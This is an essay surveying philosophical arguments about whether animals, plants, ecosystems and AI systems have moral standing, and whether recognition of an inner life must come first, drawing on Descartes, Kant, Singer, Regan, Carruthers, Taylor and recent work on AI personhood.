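# Moral standing of non-human beings: must they first be recognised as having an inner life?

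## Moral standing, inner life and recognition: the terms of the question

Philosophers who study the moral standing of non-human beings ask which animals, plants, rivers, machines and other entities matter morally for their own sake, and why. Hardly anyone doubts that human adults matter in this way. There is less agreement about non-humans, and the disputed cases include great apes, fish, trees, ecosystems and computer programs.

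Many people assume that we can stand in an ethical relation to a being only after we recognise that it has an inner life. This assumption combines two requirements, that the being has an inner life and that somebody recognises it. The two do not always go together. Crabs might feel pain even if nobody believed they felt anything, and a child may credit a doll with feelings it lacks. A further difficulty is that the word "recognise" covers several quite different acts.

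### Standing and duties

An entity has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines the term this way and treats "moral status" and "moral considerability" as synonyms for it. In its example, an animal has moral standing if there is at least some moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for others. Sebo's handbook chapter *Moral Circle Explosion* contrasts a person with a painting. It may be wrong to destroy either, but the reason to spare the painting is only for the sake of the people who care about it.

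Standing therefore differs from value. A river can be worth a great deal to the humans and animals that depend on it, and legislators can give it legal rights to benefit them. Sebo points out that neither fact settles whether the river matters for its own sake.

The same contrast separates direct from indirect duties. A person owes a direct duty to the being itself. An indirect duty concerns the being, but the person owes it to somebody else. If you scratch your neighbour's car, you wrong your neighbour, not the car. It is less clear whether someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog or only the people who look after it. Kant held that cruelty to animals is bad because it may lead us to mistreat human beings, which makes our duty to avoid it indirect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, such arguments may give us excellent reasons to treat an animal *as if* it had standing, but they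 do not show that it has any, because these reasons are for the sake of others.

One way to tell the two kinds of duty apart is to imagine a case with no one else to whom the duty could be owed. *Moral Status*, a chapter in a book on bioethics, describes a man who beats an ownerless bird to death for no reason, and no other person will ever find out. The act still seems wrong, and the chapter concludes that only the bird's own standing can explain why. A follower of Kant could reply that the man himself remains, and that the beating may coarsen him. But the example does rule out a duty to an owner or to offended onlookers.

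A being with moral standing is a moral patient, whether or not it can act rightly or wrongly. A newborn baby is the usual example. She has no duties and cannot understand any, but adults have duties to her. Most human adults are also moral agents, meaning beings who can have duties.

The standard definition is not entirely neutral between moral theories. Many philosophers add that whoever mistreats a being with standing *wrongs* that being. Utilitarians, who judge an act by the overall welfare it produces, don't need this addition, because for them a being has standing when its welfare counts towards the total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the reasons that make up full moral status, the highest degree of moral status, apply to every moral agent. A parent has one reason not to kill her child because of the child's status. She has a second because the child is hers, but that reason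 is not part of the child's status. Anyone who thinks that standing arises from relationships has to dispute this part of the definition.

### Inner life and sentience

A being has an inner life, or interiority, if it has a point of view of its own, with experiences, feelings or aims. Most dog owners suppose that a dog that runs to greet them has one. Some authors count experience of any kind as an inner life, while others also require aims or a sense of self. So two philosophers who seem to disagree about whether an animal has an inner life may only be using the phrase differently.

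Sentience, a narrower notion, is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of a child who touches a hot pan. A report for the British government, *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Birch, Browning and colleagues, 2021), defines it a little more loosely as the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, pleasure, hunger, warmth, comfort and excitement. One can at least imagine an inner life without sentience in the first sense. A creature that saw shapes and colours but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would have a minimal point of view.

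A tomato plant without water wilts, and in a plain sense things are going badly for it. Philosophers say the plant has a good of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it whether or not it feels anything. They disagree about whether this amounts to having interests. *Moral Status* says that only a being for whom matters can go better or worse from its own point of view has interests, so plants have none. Defenders of what Sebo calls biocentrism think that biological needs are enough. Laitinen (2007) takes a middle position in *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*. He writes that plants have interests, but that nobody can wrong a plant in the way one can wrong a person, who has a viewpoint, can suffer, and expects certain treatment from others.

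### What "recognition" can mean

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* lists three everyday uses of the word "recognise". We recognise that we have made a mistake, we recognise a friend in the street, and we recognise someone's status, achievements or rights. A slightly different division works better here, because much of the dispute over non-human beings depends on the difference between respecting rights that someone already has and giving her rights.

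Recognition can mean, first, identifying what is there, as when a naturalist lifts a stone and recognises a woodlouse. Identifying the woodlouse does not by itself commit the naturalist to anything. Even a torturer identifies his victim's pain accurately, and relies on this to torture him.

Recognition can also mean acknowledging a claim, which is to accept that something gives you a reason to act. A driver who stops at a crossing acknowledges a pedestrian's claim to cross, which she had before the driver saw her. The terms come from Ikäheimo and Laitinen (2009), in *Analyzing Recognition*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, these two keep "acknowledgement" for norms, values and insights, while other philosophers apply it to persons too.

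Finally, recognition can confer a status. Laitinen's example is citizenship. Officials who grant it make the applicant a citizen, with new rights and duties, rather than discovering that she already was one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar contrast between two models of recognition. On the response model, people recognise features that are already there, and those features explain why they ought to recognise them. On the generation model, recognition itself produces the status or the reasons.

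The word "recognised" can carry all three meanings at once. *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (London School of Economics, 2021) announced the British government's response to the review by Birch and colleagues. The scientists had identified strong evidence that these animals can experience pain. Ministers acknowledged the evidence as a reason to protect them. The government also set out to give them a new legal status by extending an animal welfare bill to cover them. The objection that Parliament cannot make a lobster sentient is correct about the first kind of recognition but does not address the third.

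Much of the philosophical literature uses "recognition" in a narrower sense. In the tradition that goes back to Hegel, recognition is mutual: two people each take the other to be free and equal. If only those who can recognise others can properly be recognised, crabs and rivers are excluded by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on recognition contrasts this narrow reading with a wide one, on which recognising something means giving its valuable features adequate regard, and animals and even inanimate nature can qualify. The question of non-human standing needs the wide reading, because the narrow one settles it by definition, without any study of the animals themselves.

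### Three ways in which recognition could come first

Suppose someone claims that recognition is a prerequisite of ethical relations with other beings. The claim has at least three senses.

In the constitutive sense, recognition creates moral standing. Standing would then be like citizenship or the value of a banknote, which would vanish if everybody stopped treating people as citizens and paper as money. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind about persons. In a passage that Laitinen quotes, he says that our treating something in a certain way is "somehow and to some extent constitutive of its being a person".

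In the epistemic sense, recognition is how we come to know of a moral standing that a being has whether or not we recognise it, just as an X-ray lets a doctor find a fracture that might otherwise go unnoticed. The mild form of this view holds that we need evidence of a being's inner life before we can know that the being matters. A stronger form holds that no amount of evidence will show us another being's claim unless we already look at that being with a certain kind of attention or sympathy.

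In the practical sense, recognition is what moves us to act. A smoker may know the risks for twenty years and stop only when a friend falls ill. He learns nothing new about tobacco from the illness, but he now acts on what he already knew.

A philosopher can accept one of these and reject the others, or hold that recognition constitutes something other than basic standing. Laitinen does the latter, arguing that being a person in the full sense depends partly on others' recognition, while the basic moral demands on how people treat someone rest on her capacities alone.

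### The cook and the crab

A cook drops a live crab into boiling water. She is not cruel. She believes that a crab feels nothing and that its movements in the pot are reflexes. Her belief contradicts the conclusion of Birch and colleagues, but IBTimes UK's *NYC Lawmakers Move To Ban Restaurants From Throwing Live Lobsters and Crabs* reports that experts have disagreed over how to interpret the animals' responses.

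If recognition is constitutive, whether the cook wrongs the crab depends on whose recognition counts. If it is her own, she does not wrong the crab, because she does not believe it is sentient. If it is her society's, the same crab might have standing in a country where people believe crabs are sentient and lose it when shipped to one where they do not. Laitinen raises what he calls a moral objection to views of this kind. Where racism or sexism is consistent, its victims go unrecognised, so these views imply that the victims lack the moral status that racists and sexists deny them. Anyone who defends the constitutive sense has to show how to avoid this implication, for crabs as well as for people.

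If recognition is not constitutive, whether the cook wrongs the crab depends on whether the crab has whatever gives a being standing, not on the cook's opinion. Laitinen (2012), in *Misrecognition, Misrecognition, and Fallibility*, argues that the claims a person has on others can hold whether or not anyone expresses or believes in them, so everybody concerned may be mistaken. If the same is true of crabs, the cook may wrong the crab without realising it. Whether she is to blame is a separate question. A doctor who prescribes a drug that all the experts wrongly think safe has harmed her patient, but few people would blame her.

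Even if the cook were right about the crab's feelings, that would not quite settle the matter. Someone who thinks every living thing has standing would still count the crab's death as a loss to the crab. But on that view it is hard to see why boiling should be worse than a quicker death, whereas someone who cares about sentience would object mostly to the minutes the crab spends in the pot.

To judge whether the crab feels pain, the cook could read the review by Birch and colleagues, which draws on over 300 scientific studies, and weigh it against the doubts. That would be recognition as identification, and it might still leave her unmoved. Laitinen distinguishes failing to notice someone's features, failing to see the claim that goes with them, and failing to care enough to act. If the crab does feel pain, the cook as described fails in the first way. A second cook might accept that the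 crab feels pain but deny that a crab's pain counts for anything. A third might agree that it counts and boil the crab anyway because the restaurant is full. Laitinen adds that the last failure seems more insulting than the first. That is plausible with people, but it presupposes a victim who can take offence, and the crab presumably suffers equally in all three cases.

A new belief might be enough to make the cook act differently. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) cites a YouGov poll in which almost 80% of the British public called it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive *if* they experience pain. Most respondents therefore already accept the moral premise, and someone who shares their view but doubts that the animals feel pain lacks only the factual one. Still, people can tell a pollster that a practice is unacceptable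 without having to change what they do.

The cook could also change her method without coming to believe anything new about crabs. The bill that IBTimes UK describes would fine New York restaurants up to $100 for repeat offences, and she might obey it only to avoid the fine. Official recognition can also leave kitchen practice largely unchanged. In *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong*, Hedges, a member of the Welsh parliament, writes that restaurants in Wales still boil lobsters alive, although a 2022 Act recognises lobsters as sentient and ministers agree that the method is unacceptable. He does not report what the cooks believe, so we cannot tell from his example whether they are unpersuaded or have other reasons for continuing.

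### The main answers

Philosophers have given four main answers about what comes first, though not all in the same sense of "prerequisite". The capacity view puts the inner life first, holding that a being has standing because of what it can feel, experience or want, whether or not anyone has noticed. Others hold that no inner life is needed, because a living thing, a species or an ecosystem can matter for its own sake without feeling anything. A third group puts an ethical attitude first. Axel Honneth, for example, argues that recognising other people comes before knowing facts about them, so our grasp of another person's mind already rests on a kind of involvement with them. On the relational view, standing arises from the dealings people have with an entity, and its capacities do not fix that standing beforehand.

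## Arguments that standing depends on an inner life

The capacity view can exclude animals as well as include them, depending on which capacity a philosopher chooses and which creatures he thinks have it. Descartes wrote in his *Correspondence* that people who kill or eat animals are not even under suspicion of a crime. His reason was that animals do not think. Kant also concluded that we owe animals nothing directly, but he did not need to deny that a dog can suffer.

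### Descartes and the animal machine

Descartes's argument starts from things that people do without thinking. We often walk and eat while thinking of something else, and when we fall we put out our hands to protect our heads even if we have resolved not to. He had heard that sleepwalkers swim across rivers in which they would drown if awake. If the human body can do these things without thought, an animal's body might do everything the animal does without thought. In a letter of 1646 to the Marquess of Newcastle, he compared the swallows that come in spring to clocks, which tell the time better than our judgement does.

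Descartes accepted only language as an outward sign of thought, and only when the speaker was not just expressing a passion. If a magpie learns to say "hullo" to its mistress because she always gives it a titbit, he thought, the word expresses only its wish to eat. Deaf people who invent signs to convey their thoughts pass his test, but he believed that no animal does. He also argued that if animals thought as we do, they would have immortal souls, which he could not believe of oysters and sponges.

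Descartes did not claim to have proved that animals lack thought. In 1649 he told the English philosopher Henry More that nobody could prove this, since the human mind "doesn't reach into their hearts". He added that he did not deny animals sensation, in so far as it depends on a part of the body.

Scholars disagree about how much this last remark concedes. In *Animal rights and wrongs*, Scruton takes Descartes to have held that no mental processes accompany what happens in an animal's body. John Cottingham argues for a milder reading in *Brute to the Brutes*. According to *Descartes on Animals* (1992), Cottingham separates seven claims, which run from "animals are machines" to "animals are totally without feeling". Nobody disputes that Descartes held the first five, which include the claims that animals do not think and have no language. Cottingham argues that these five claims did not commit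 Descartes to saying that animals feel nothing.

If Cottingham is right, Descartes's reasoning is weakest at its moral step, from "animals do not think" to "killing them is no crime". Neither letter explains why a creature that feels but does not think should have no moral claim on us.

### Kant's indirect duties

Kant held that our duties about animals are indirect because of how he understood owing something to somebody. In a passage from the *Metaphysics of Morals* quoted in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, he says that a person has a duty to someone when that someone's will binds him. For him, only a person, meaning a rational being, has a will that can do this, and animals are not rational, so they cannot bind us. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) reports that, in his terms, we have duties *with regard to* animals but none *towards* them. According to *A direct Kantian duty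 to animals*, this gives animals the same moral status as material objects that feel nothing.

*The Moral Status of Animals*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes Kant's example of a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. According to Kant, the man fails in no duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but he damages his own humanity and becomes harder towards other people.

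Whether cruelty to animals makes people hard towards one another is a question for psychologists. Fieldhouse (2004), in *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics*, calls Kant's theory weak partly because it rests on this empirical claim, which may be false. Allen Wood argued that if people who torment puppies worked off their aggression and were gentler with one another afterwards, Kant's reasoning would seem to make tormenting puppies a duty. A Kantian can answer that human beings are not like this, which is probably true. But the wrong someone does by setting fire to a cat should not depend on how it affects his temper.

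Wood and O'Neill (1998) each contribute a paper to *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature*. Wood defends Kant's theory and most of his conclusions but criticises how Kant argued about animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes to fix the argument by counting as directly considerable any being that has part of a rational nature or what he calls its "infrastructure", or that once had or could come to have a rational nature. Many animals would qualify because they have parts of what makes reasoning possible.

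Christine Korsgaard, another Kantian, argues that many of the concerns we demand others respect, such as avoiding pain, come from our being animals and have nothing to do with our being rational. She concludes that if we treat these concerns as worth respecting in ourselves, we have no good reason to dismiss them in a dog. Korsgaard keeps Kant's idea that only rational beings make moral demands, but rejects his inference that those demands can protect only rational beings.

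### Bentham, Singer and Regan

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, compared the treatment of animals to slavery in a work of the 1780s. He wrote that the French had already discovered that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor, and that people might one day see that the number of a creature's legs is no better reason. He also rejected reason and speech as dividing lines, and said the question to ask about animals was "Can they suffer?"

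Bentham's question "Can they suffer?" implies an argument. A difference between two creatures justifies leaving one of them to a tormentor only if it is relevant to what is bad about torment, which is the suffering. Skin, number of legs and the power of speech don't affect whether a creature suffers. So any creature that can suffer has a claim not to be left to its tormentor. Kant would reject the first step, because he thought reason mattered as the source of obligation, not as something that makes pain worse.

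Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose *Animal Liberation* came out in 1975, turned Bentham's thought into a principle of equal consideration of interests:

1. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. Equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
3. Many animals can suffer.
4. So an animal's suffering deserves the same weight as equal suffering in a human being.

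Most of the controversy is about giving equal weight to the interests of other species. Singer defends this by analogy with racism. A racist gives more weight to the interests of his own race when they clash with those of another, and a "speciesist" does the same for his own species. Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s and Singer made it popular. Giving interests equal weight does not require us to treat a mouse like a man. *Moral Status*, a bioethics chapter, accepts a version of equal consideration but gives much higher priority to saving a person's life than a simple animal's, because a person has friendships and projects to lose as well as pleasant experiences.

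The principle also does not rule out killing animals for food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utilitarian may accept the painless killing of an animal that has lived well if people would otherwise go hungry. But American factory farms confine and slaughter an estimated 8 billion animals a year, and a utilitarian could accept this only if ending the practice would cause more suffering than it would prevent.

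Scruton complains that Singer and his allies dwell on what humans share with animals and overlook the difference between moral beings, who can follow an argument about duty, and the rest of nature. The difference is real, but a newborn can't follow such an argument either, and we still have duties to her. Scruton's defence of favouritism is stronger. He writes that dogs, cats and horses contribute to our households almost as if under a long-standing treaty, and that it would show a lack of conscience not to prefer them. A defender of Singer could agree that I owe walks and dinners to my own dog and not to a stray, but it wouldn't follow that the stray's broken leg hurts less or that its pain counts for less.

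Tom Regan, an American philosopher, thought that Singer's principle protected animals too weakly, because a large enough benefit to others could always outweigh their interests. His own argument begins with human beings who are not rational persons in Kant's sense, such as young children. They have inherent value, which does not depend on their usefulness to anyone. Rationality cannot give them this value, since they lack it. Regan proposed that they have it because each of them is the "subject of a life". They want and prefer things, feel, remember and expect, and how their lives go matters to them whatever other people think. Some animals are also subjects of a life, so they too have inherent value, and anyone who treats them as a mere resource violates their rights.

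Singer's and Regan's theories differ on cases such as a medical experiment that kills fifty monkeys and saves five hundred people. Singer's principle could permit the experiment. In Regan's view, it would violate the monkeys' rights, and even if dire circumstances justified it, it would remain a wrong for which somebody owed compensation or reform. Regan's description of a subject of a life also requires more than sentience. A crab that feels pain but has no memories or expectations doesn't fit that description, though it would still have moral standing under Singer's theory.

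### The argument from species overlap

Regan's appeal to young children is one use of an argument that runs through the whole debate. Philosophers have usually called it the argument from "marginal cases", which is an unfortunate name for infants and disabled people. "Species overlap" is better, because the argument depends on the fact that no sophisticated mental ability belongs to every human being and to no animal. It goes like this:

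1. Infants and people with severe, permanent cognitive impairments have moral standing.
2. Some of them lack reason, speech and a developed sense of self.
3. So a being can have standing without reason, speech or a developed sense of self.
4. So an animal's lack of these abilities does not show that it lacks standing.
5. Some animals share with these human beings whatever does give them standing, such as the capacity to suffer.
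6. So those animals have standing too.

The first two premises imply that lack of reason does not exclude an animal from moral standing, and this is the strongest part of the argument. It refutes anyone who says that an animal has no claims because it cannot talk but would not say the same about a baby. The rest of the argument needs further support, because it assumes that the human beings in question owe their standing to something that animals share.

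Several philosophers have proposed grounds for moral standing that animals don't share. One is the potential to reason, which a baby has and a rabbit doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the grounds of moral status gives Joel Feinberg's reply that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. Defenders of potential can answer that we do treat it as a reason, for instance when we give extra lessons to a child who could become a fine musician. But the potential to reason can't ground the standing of a person with a severe, lifelong cognitive impairment, who is one of the people the argument is about.

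Another proposal bases moral standing on the kind a being belongs to. Carl Cohen has argued that a human being who cannot reason still belongs to a kind whose members characteristically do. *Moral Status* objects that every human being also belongs to the kinds primate, mammal and vertebrate, and that picking out the species as the kind that matters is arbitrary. This seems right as far as biology goes. Cohen's defenders need to show that species membership matters for some other reason, perhaps how human beings live together, but their explanation would then no longer rest on biology or on the individual's capacities.

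The argument also leaves open which of our beliefs to give up. It shows that three beliefs are inconsistent: that severely impaired people have full standing, that most animals don't, and that standing depends on a being's own mental capacities. Singer and Regan respond by raising the standing of animals. A harsher philosopher could instead lower the standing of some humans, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers have questioned or abandoned the common view that all conscious humans have full and equal standing. Cora Diamond and Alice Crary reject the demand for a capacity that justifies standing. For those who accept that demand, the argument is a reason to make their beliefs consistent, but it doesn't require them to treat animals better.

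The argument also does not show that animals have the same standing as people. Even if a baby and a rabbit both count because they can suffer, the baby may count for more on other grounds.

### Carruthers's contract

Peter Carruthers denies that animals have direct standing, and his argument does not depend on whether they suffer. As a contractualist, he takes moral rules to be the ones that rational agents would agree to live by. These agents choose rules to protect agents like themselves. Animals cannot take part in the choice and no one represents them, so the rules give them no direct protection. On this view, someone who tortures a cat does not wrong the cat, though he may show a cruel character or distress the people who love it.

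A baby cannot take part in the agreement either, so the argument seems to exclude babies too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers and other contractualists answer that it includes them, because people could reasonably refuse any agreement that gave too little standing to their children and to others they care about, including relatives with severe impairments.

Critics have asked for whose sake the rules then protect the baby. If they protect her because her parents would otherwise refuse to sign, she seems to be protected for somebody else's sake, like the neighbour's car. The encyclopedia's entry leaves this dispute open. Another objection is that some people love their dogs more than their cousins. A contractualist can reply that nearly everyone cares about some child and that far fewer people would reject an agreement over a dog. But that makes the dog's exclusion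 depend on how many people love dogs, and a contract in a nation of devoted dog owners might have to protect dogs.

Mark Rowlands raises a deeper objection by extending an argument from John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, talents or social position, because he thought nobody deserves these advantages. Rowlands argues that nobody deserves to be born rational either. If the choosers did not know whether they would be rational agents or pigs, they would protect pigs. Carruthers can reply that this assumes its conclusion, since the reason for hiding rationality is that we already think pigs matter. That reply is fair against someone who starts only from a bargain among agents, but it has less force against someone who already accepts Rawls's reason for hiding talents and wealth.

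A simpler reply to Carruthers is that a rule can protect those who had no part in making it. A parliament made up entirely of adults can ban beating children, and do so for the children's own sake. Carruthers needs to explain why moral rules can't work the same way, and the fact that only rational agents can agree to them doesn't explain it.

### Which part of an inner life counts?

Philosophers who tie standing to an inner life disagree about which part of it matters. *Moral Status* defends sentience in the narrow sense, the capacity to feel good or bad, because it holds that only beings with interests have standing. It argues that desires couldn't give interests to a being without feelings, since wanting food partly means being disposed to feel satisfied when it comes and frustrated when it doesn't. A being that never felt good or bad about anything would therefore want nothing, and nobody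 could harm it. Many environmental philosophers reject this link between standing and feeling.

David Chalmers argues against the narrow view by imagining extreme versions of the Vulcans, the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*. They are conscious and can see colours, hear sounds and think, but they feel no pleasure, pain or emotion of any kind. They may still have serious aims, such as understanding the universe. Chalmers thinks it would plainly be wrong to kill a Vulcan for a trivial gain. If so, a being can have standing without being able to feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, name Chalmers and Lee as defenders of this position. They name Carruthers and Levy, among others, as opponents who deny that conscious experience in general has the moral importance people attach to it.

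Most readers probably agree that killing Chalmers's Vulcan would be wrong, but the reason is less clear, because the Vulcan has both experiences and aims. We can imagine a creature with experiences but no aims, which stares at a patch of blue forever and doesn't care whether the blue continues. It is much harder to say what this creature would lose if it stopped existing, which suggests that the Vulcan's aims are a large part of why killing it would be wrong. A defender of the narrow view can also question whether the Vulcan has aims in the full sense. If wanting something involves a tendency to feel satisfied on getting it, the Vulcan doesn't really want to understand the universe.

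Some philosophers put aims first and ground standing in agency. Sebo distinguishes propositional agency, the ability to act on judgements about what one ought to do, from perceptual agency, the ability to act on how things appear to one, as when a fox sees a hole as a place to hide. He thinks that many animals have perceptual agency and that humans rely on it for much of the day. Wilcox holds that agency is necessary and sufficient for standing, but he also thinks that all agents are sentient and all sentient beings are agents. His view therefore gives standing to the same animals as the sentience view, and the two views differ only over what we owe them.

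Whether only suffering matters, or agency does too, can make a large difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to engineer farm animals that cannot feel pain. If only suffering matters, keeping such a hen in a small cage is not a moral problem. If her agency also matters, it is still a problem, because the cage stops her from doing most of what she is trying to do.

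Scruton argues that animals first have a genuine claim on our moral concern when they can hold beliefs about the world, though he allows that an oyster's sensations, if it has any, should be taken into account. A terrier, for example, believes that the rat is in the hole and is surprised to find the hole empty. Scruton says this capacity for belief lets us relate to the terrier as we cannot relate to a creature that merely reacts, because we can change the terrier's view of things.

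### Is a flicker of sentience enough?

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take the case for agency to its extreme by asking whether a being with no experience at all could be a person, with the same standing as a human adult. They start from Rawls's later political philosophy, in which he tried to define a citizen without relying on any disputed theory of the mind or soul. In that account, a person has two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved to act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is worth doing in life.

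They argue that neither power requires feeling or consciousness, so an AI system that experienced nothing could in principle have both and would then be a person. They don't think any current system has these powers, or that future ones will acquire them unless somebody designs them to.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use a thought experiment to argue against adding sentience to Rawls's list. An AI system has both moral powers but no experience. An upgrade then gives it the faint sentience of a shrimp and changes nothing else. If persons must be sentient, this one step takes the system from the moral position of a chair to that of a full and equal citizen. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call this "wildly disproportionate". They argue that the grounds of a status should be as weighty as the status itself, and that such faint sentience is too slight to ground full and equal citizenship.

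The argument that a mere flicker of sentience could not make such a large moral difference is weaker than it looks, because the flicker makes that difference only in combination with the system's other powers. One senator's vote can turn a bill into law when it is the last vote needed, and nobody thinks that vote is as weighty as the law. Someone who requires sentience can say that the system already had impressive powers before the upgrade that made it sentient, but that nothing mattered to it until then.

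The paper's answer is that an extra condition for a status is arbitrary unless it contributes to the reason for granting that status. On its account, the reason for citizenship is fair cooperation, and a system that keeps its agreements and argues for its share cooperates just as well without feeling anything. The disagreement is therefore about the purpose of personhood. Sentience is an unnecessary condition if personhood exists only to organise cooperation, but it belongs there if personhood also exists to protect beings who have something to lose from their own point of view, in which case the shrimp-like system presents no puzzle.

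They argue more convincingly against requiring a higher degree of sentience. If persons had to be about as sentient as human beings, a system with both moral powers and the feelings of a dolphin would be no more a person than a rock is. If personhood instead came in degrees matching degrees of sentience, the result would be something like a caste system. A man whose pleasures and pains were all unusually faint would rank below his neighbours, which the authors call ghastly, and few people would disagree.

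Howells-Whitaker and Lazar distinguish the consideration we owe to sentient beings from the respect we owe to persons. Their objection concerns only personhood, so none of this counts against the moral standing of a shrimp. Even if feeling slight pain is not enough to make an animal a person, it may be enough to make boiling that animal slowly wrong.

### Standing before recognition

Almost all these philosophers, including those who exclude animals, base moral standing on a fact about the being that holds whether or not anyone has noticed it. If dogs can suffer, they suffered in 1649 regardless of what Descartes wrote to More, and on Singer's view their suffering already counted. Regan says explicitly that a subject's welfare matters to it whatever others think. Even for Kant, a rational creature that we mistook for a thing would have had claims on us all along. On these views, when we recognise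 a being's standing, we discover something that was already true. Korsgaard describes this as perception: "When you pity a suffering animal, it is because you are perceiving a reason."

People can therefore wrong a being that nobody recognises as having an inner life. If pain is what matters and the crab feels it, the cook wrongs the crab.

Carruthers's theory fits this order only in part. A rational adult has standing because of what rational agents *would* agree to, so his neighbours cannot remove it by ignoring him. A baby's standing, however, rests on the attachments of people who can bargain. If the adults of a species cared nothing for their young, they would have no contractual reason to protect them. So although the contract begins from a capacity, it makes babies' standing depend on other people's attitudes.

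Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that if standing requires sentience, we are likely to overlook machines that have standing. AI systems might become persons without our realising it and with no means of proving it, because nobody can prove to a determined sceptic that they have inner experience. This is one reason the two prefer grounds for standing that can be observed in conduct. They add that it would be insulting to examine a fellow citizen's inner states before granting her equality, so an agent that reasons and keeps its commitments as well as we do should have the benefit of the doubt. A crab cannot argue its own case, so people have to work out from its behaviour and nervous system whether it feels anything, and the evidence may stay inconclusive.

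These facts do not depend on our beliefs, but that does not prove that they are what gives a being standing. Someone who thinks that standing arises from relations can agree that the dogs of 1649 suffered and that Descartes's opinion did not change that. To conclude that he was wrong about what people owed them, we also need the moral premise that suffering, agency or being the subject of a life gives a creature a claim on others. Bentham, Singer and Regan support that premise mainly by asking us to be consistent about cases we already accept, such as the baby's.

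## Arguments from environmental philosophy: living things, ecosystems and attention before proof

Suppose a gardener fells a healthy oak because it shades his lawn. If oaks feel nothing, Singer's principle gives the oak no claim of its own, and felling it can wrong only the squirrels that lived in it or the neighbours who liked it. Some environmental philosophers reply that the oak has standing anyway, because standing does not require an inner life. Others think we should give other beings our consideration before we know what, if anything, goes on inside them.

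### Being alive

The American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster argued in "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978) that being alive is enough for moral standing. He separated whether a being counts at all from how much it counts. An oak might count, but far less than a child, so someone who gives it standing does not have to treat felling it as murder.

Goodpaster's case against stopping at sentience starts from biology. Pain helps an animal avoid things that threaten its life, as when a fox that has burnt its nose keeps away from fires. He took this to suggest that feeling matters as a means to staying alive, which is more basic. He admitted that this was not a proof, and the argument is rather weak. Parents' love for their children probably evolved because it helped the children survive, but nobody concludes that love matters only as a means to survival.

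Goodpaster had a better argument against Joel Feinberg, who held that plants have no interests because their supposed needs only reflect what people want from them, as when a lawn "needs" feeding because somebody wants it green. Goodpaster replied that a plant's need for water and light is its own. A tree on an island nobody has ever visited still dies in a drought. This seems right, and it shows that plants can do well or badly regardless of what people want, though it doesn't yet show that anybody has a reason to care how they do.

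One objection to giving every living thing moral standing is that nobody could then weed a garden or eat. Goodpaster replied that we can acknowledge a living thing's claim in principle even if we would starve by acting on it. This is a fair reply, but it means that a weed's claim would hardly ever change how people treat weeds.

### A good of its own

Paul Taylor, another American philosopher, tried to explain why we should care about living things. His theory in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981) combines an attitude of respect for nature, a set of beliefs that supports it, and rules of conduct that express it. One of the beliefs is that living things are "unified systems of organized activity" and that each seeks its own good. He identifies an organism's good with "the full development of its biological powers" (quoted in *Unified Teleology*). For an oak, this would include growing,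 resisting disease and producing acorns.

Taylor did not think that having a good of its own proves a thing has moral worth. A doctor can know what a tapeworm needs to flourish and still want it dead. To connect an organism's good to our reasons for acting, Taylor also argued that people belong to the same community of life as other organisms and have no sound basis for thinking themselves superior. Someone who sees the world this way will find it fitting to respect each living thing for its own sake. But these beliefs don't entail that attitude, so a reader can accept all of Taylor's biology and still decline the attitude without contradicting herself.

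The outlook is strictly egalitarian, and Gene Spitler objected that it makes killing insects and wildflowers as bad as killing people. *In Defense of Biocentrism* (Taylor 1983) defends the outlook against this and other objections. In his later book *Respect for Nature*, Taylor worked out rules for conflicts. For example, people may kill organisms that endanger them, and a basic interest such as staying alive outweighs a trivial one, whatever the species. These rules make the view easier to follow, but someone who picks wildflowers for the table still sacrifices the flowers' lives to a small pleasure, so under Taylor's rules she needs a much stronger justification than most people would think necessary.

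Taylor gave standing only to individual organisms because, according to the lecture notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, only individuals are alive. A species or a forest is not alive in the way a beetle is. Aldo Leopold, the American forester who wrote *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), had judged actions by what they do to the whole community of soil, water, plants and animals. The two approaches lead to different conclusions when too many deer are stripping a wood of its young trees. Leopold's approach supports shooting some of the deer. A follower of Taylor has to count each dead deer as a loss on the same scale as each dead sapling, and can't appeal to the health of the wood as a further good.

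### The sentientist reply and the can opener

Those who hold that moral standing requires sentience usually grant that water is good for an oak but deny that this makes the oak a moral patient, since oil is also good for an engine. Dussault explains in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities* that the most developed version of this challenge comes from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who criticised the attempt to base a thing's good on its biological functions. Sumner distinguishes being a good example of one's kind from having a life that goes well for oneself. A bonsai pine is a poor example of a pine, but we cannot say that it is worse off in the sense that matters for welfare, because it has no standpoint from which its life could be going worse.

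A follower of Taylor can say that Sumner has merely defined "welfare" so that it requires a point of view. That is partly true, but Sumner also gives a reason for the requirement, since the bonsai's small size does not seem to be a misfortune for anybody. A biocentrist, who like Taylor gives standing to every living thing, needs to explain why an organism's ends are its own while the engine's ends belong only to its owner.

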